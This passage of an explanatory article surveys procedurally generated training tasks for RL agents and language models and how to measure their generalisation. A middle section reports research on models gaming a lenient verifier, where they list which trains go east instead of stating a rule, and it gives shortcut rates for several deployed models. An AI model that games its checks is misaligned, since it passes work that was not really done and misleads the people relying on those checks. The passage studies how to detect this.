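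PlayTrain is also fast. It averaged 68,000 steps per second on a four-GPU machine with PPO and the deeper network from the CoinRun experiments. At that speed, the 200 million steps of Procgen's hard protocol take about 49 minutes, or 3.3 GPU-hours, compared with 24 GPU-hours in 2020. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference, but repeating the full Procgen curve with recent agents should now be practical. Truong and colleagues did not attempt this. They trained their agents on a new seed in every episode and tested each agent on only eight held-out seeds.

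DiscoGen, the generator that Goldie and colleagues built, produces research problems in machine learning. An agent based on a language model has to write part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss function of an image classifier. It can try out its code on some datasets, and DiscoGen then scores the code on others that the agent has not seen. If a field has $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

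$$6\,b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

The 6 comes from three possible objectives and two starting points. The agent must write at least one of the $m$ parts, which gives $2^m - 1$ choices. Each dataset is used for development, used for the final test or left unused, and the last bracket excludes cases with no development or no test data. Predicting greenhouse gases, with $m = 2$, $d = 4$ and $b = 1$, gives $6 \times 3 \times 50 = 900$ tasks.

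The formula gives about 99 billion tasks across fourteen fields, but 98% of them belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median field has about 60,000. As with mazes, a huge number of levels can differ very little from one another, and Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across the fields.

They also tested whether more tasks produce a better research agent, although they changed only its written instructions, not its network. A second model rewrote the instructions 30 times, using feedback from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They rated the resulting agents with Elo, the system used in chess. Between 1 and 30 tasks, the rating rose from 965 to 1,067 on new tasks from familiar fields and from 983 to 1,024 on held-out fields. That 41-point gain on held-out fields means winning about 56% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, and the 95% confidence intervals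 overlap. The trend is in the same direction as in the Procgen curves, but the evidence is much weaker.

### Answers that satisfy only the checker

Language models do much worse on harder versions of generated puzzles. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) compared easy and hard settings in *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 puzzle generators. The score of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell by 72% on code tasks and 34% on graph problems. The researchers suggest that models may be applying templates instead of reasoning robustly. But someone who understands long multiplication also makes more mistakes with longer numbers, so a drop on harder puzzles is poor evidence that a model is using templates. A better test would keep the difficulty the same and change only what the templates depend on.

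Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a way to do this. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains and has to give a rule that explains which ones go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model could also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A checker that only compares predicted directions with the true ones accepts both answers.

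A stricter checker renames the trains and tests the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. Renaming doesn't make the puzzle harder, so an answer that passes the first check but fails the second must depend on the names.

The researchers then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, changing only the checker. With the lenient checker, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient reward kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the strict checker, the two rewards stayed together throughout. This is good evidence that the lenient checker caused the gap, though it comes from one model, one kind of puzzle and apparently one run per checker.

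Training on more puzzles would not have prevented the shortcut, because listing the trains works on every puzzle the generator can make. A test on new puzzles with the lenient checker would therefore show no generalisation gap. More seeds didn't help with the moved coins either, although the reward in that case was correct. With the trains, the checker rewards the wrong behaviour, so methods such as PLR and ACCEL have no regret to detect.

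Some models already in use take the same shortcut. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting solved 8% and failed the rest without taking the shortcut. At the high setting, it solved 44% and gave 59 answers that passed only the lenient check. Rates varied widely, from 4 such answers in 1,000 puzzles for GPT-5 to 368 for GPT-5 nano. Helff and colleagues found no such answers from models that they believe had no reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, but they had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. Results from an open model support the link. OLMo-3 32B gave no such answers, while a later version with more reinforcement learning gave 13.

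There seems to be no equally controlled experiment on shortcuts that depend on the generator. The nearest evidence comes from DiscoGen, where agents' code often failed because it fitted only the development datasets, for instance by hard-coding the dimensions of the data. This code overfitted within one task, whereas an agent would learn a generator shortcut over many tasks. A proper test would train one model on puzzles with an accidental regularity, such as the correct option always being the longest, and another on otherwise identical puzzles without it, then test both on puzzles without it.

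### What the model already knows

A CoinRun agent starts from random weights, so it learns everything it knows about coins and saws from its training levels. A language model, however, has probably been trained on many explanations of Sudoku and sorting before it sees its first generated puzzle. Zeng and colleagues exclude their held-out kinds of task only from reinforcement learning. Their 256 kinds of task therefore can't be compared with the 10,000 levels of a Procgen game as measures of how much experience an agent needs to generalise.

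The same generated puzzles can improve one model much more than another. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles. On MATH, a separate set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, although Llama trained for more steps. Testing only one of these models would have led to a different conclusion about how well the puzzles transfer.

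Transfer between subjects is also hard to interpret. After training on algorithmic puzzles, the Qwen model's score on geometry rose from 0.8% to 23.2%. The model probably knew some geometry already and learned from the puzzles to work through problems more carefully, or to write its answer in a form that the checker could read. After training on algebra, however, its score on a set of visual pattern puzzles fell from 6.5% to 4.2%.

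Newly generated puzzles stop a model from reproducing memorised answers, but it may still use a method learned from its training data. Goldie and colleagues raise a related concern that research agents may have been pre-trained on public solutions to well-known benchmark problems.

Comparisons that start from the same model and change only its further training avoid much of this problem. Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. Training it on their 400 generated tasks raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while more training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points and took over three times as much computing time. Both runs started with the same knowledge, so the difference must come from the later training. The comparison doesn't show how a model without that knowledge would have done.

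Language models are also told the goal in words, whereas a CoinRun agent can infer it only from its reward. But the models that listed the trains did so even though they had been explicitly told to give a general rule.
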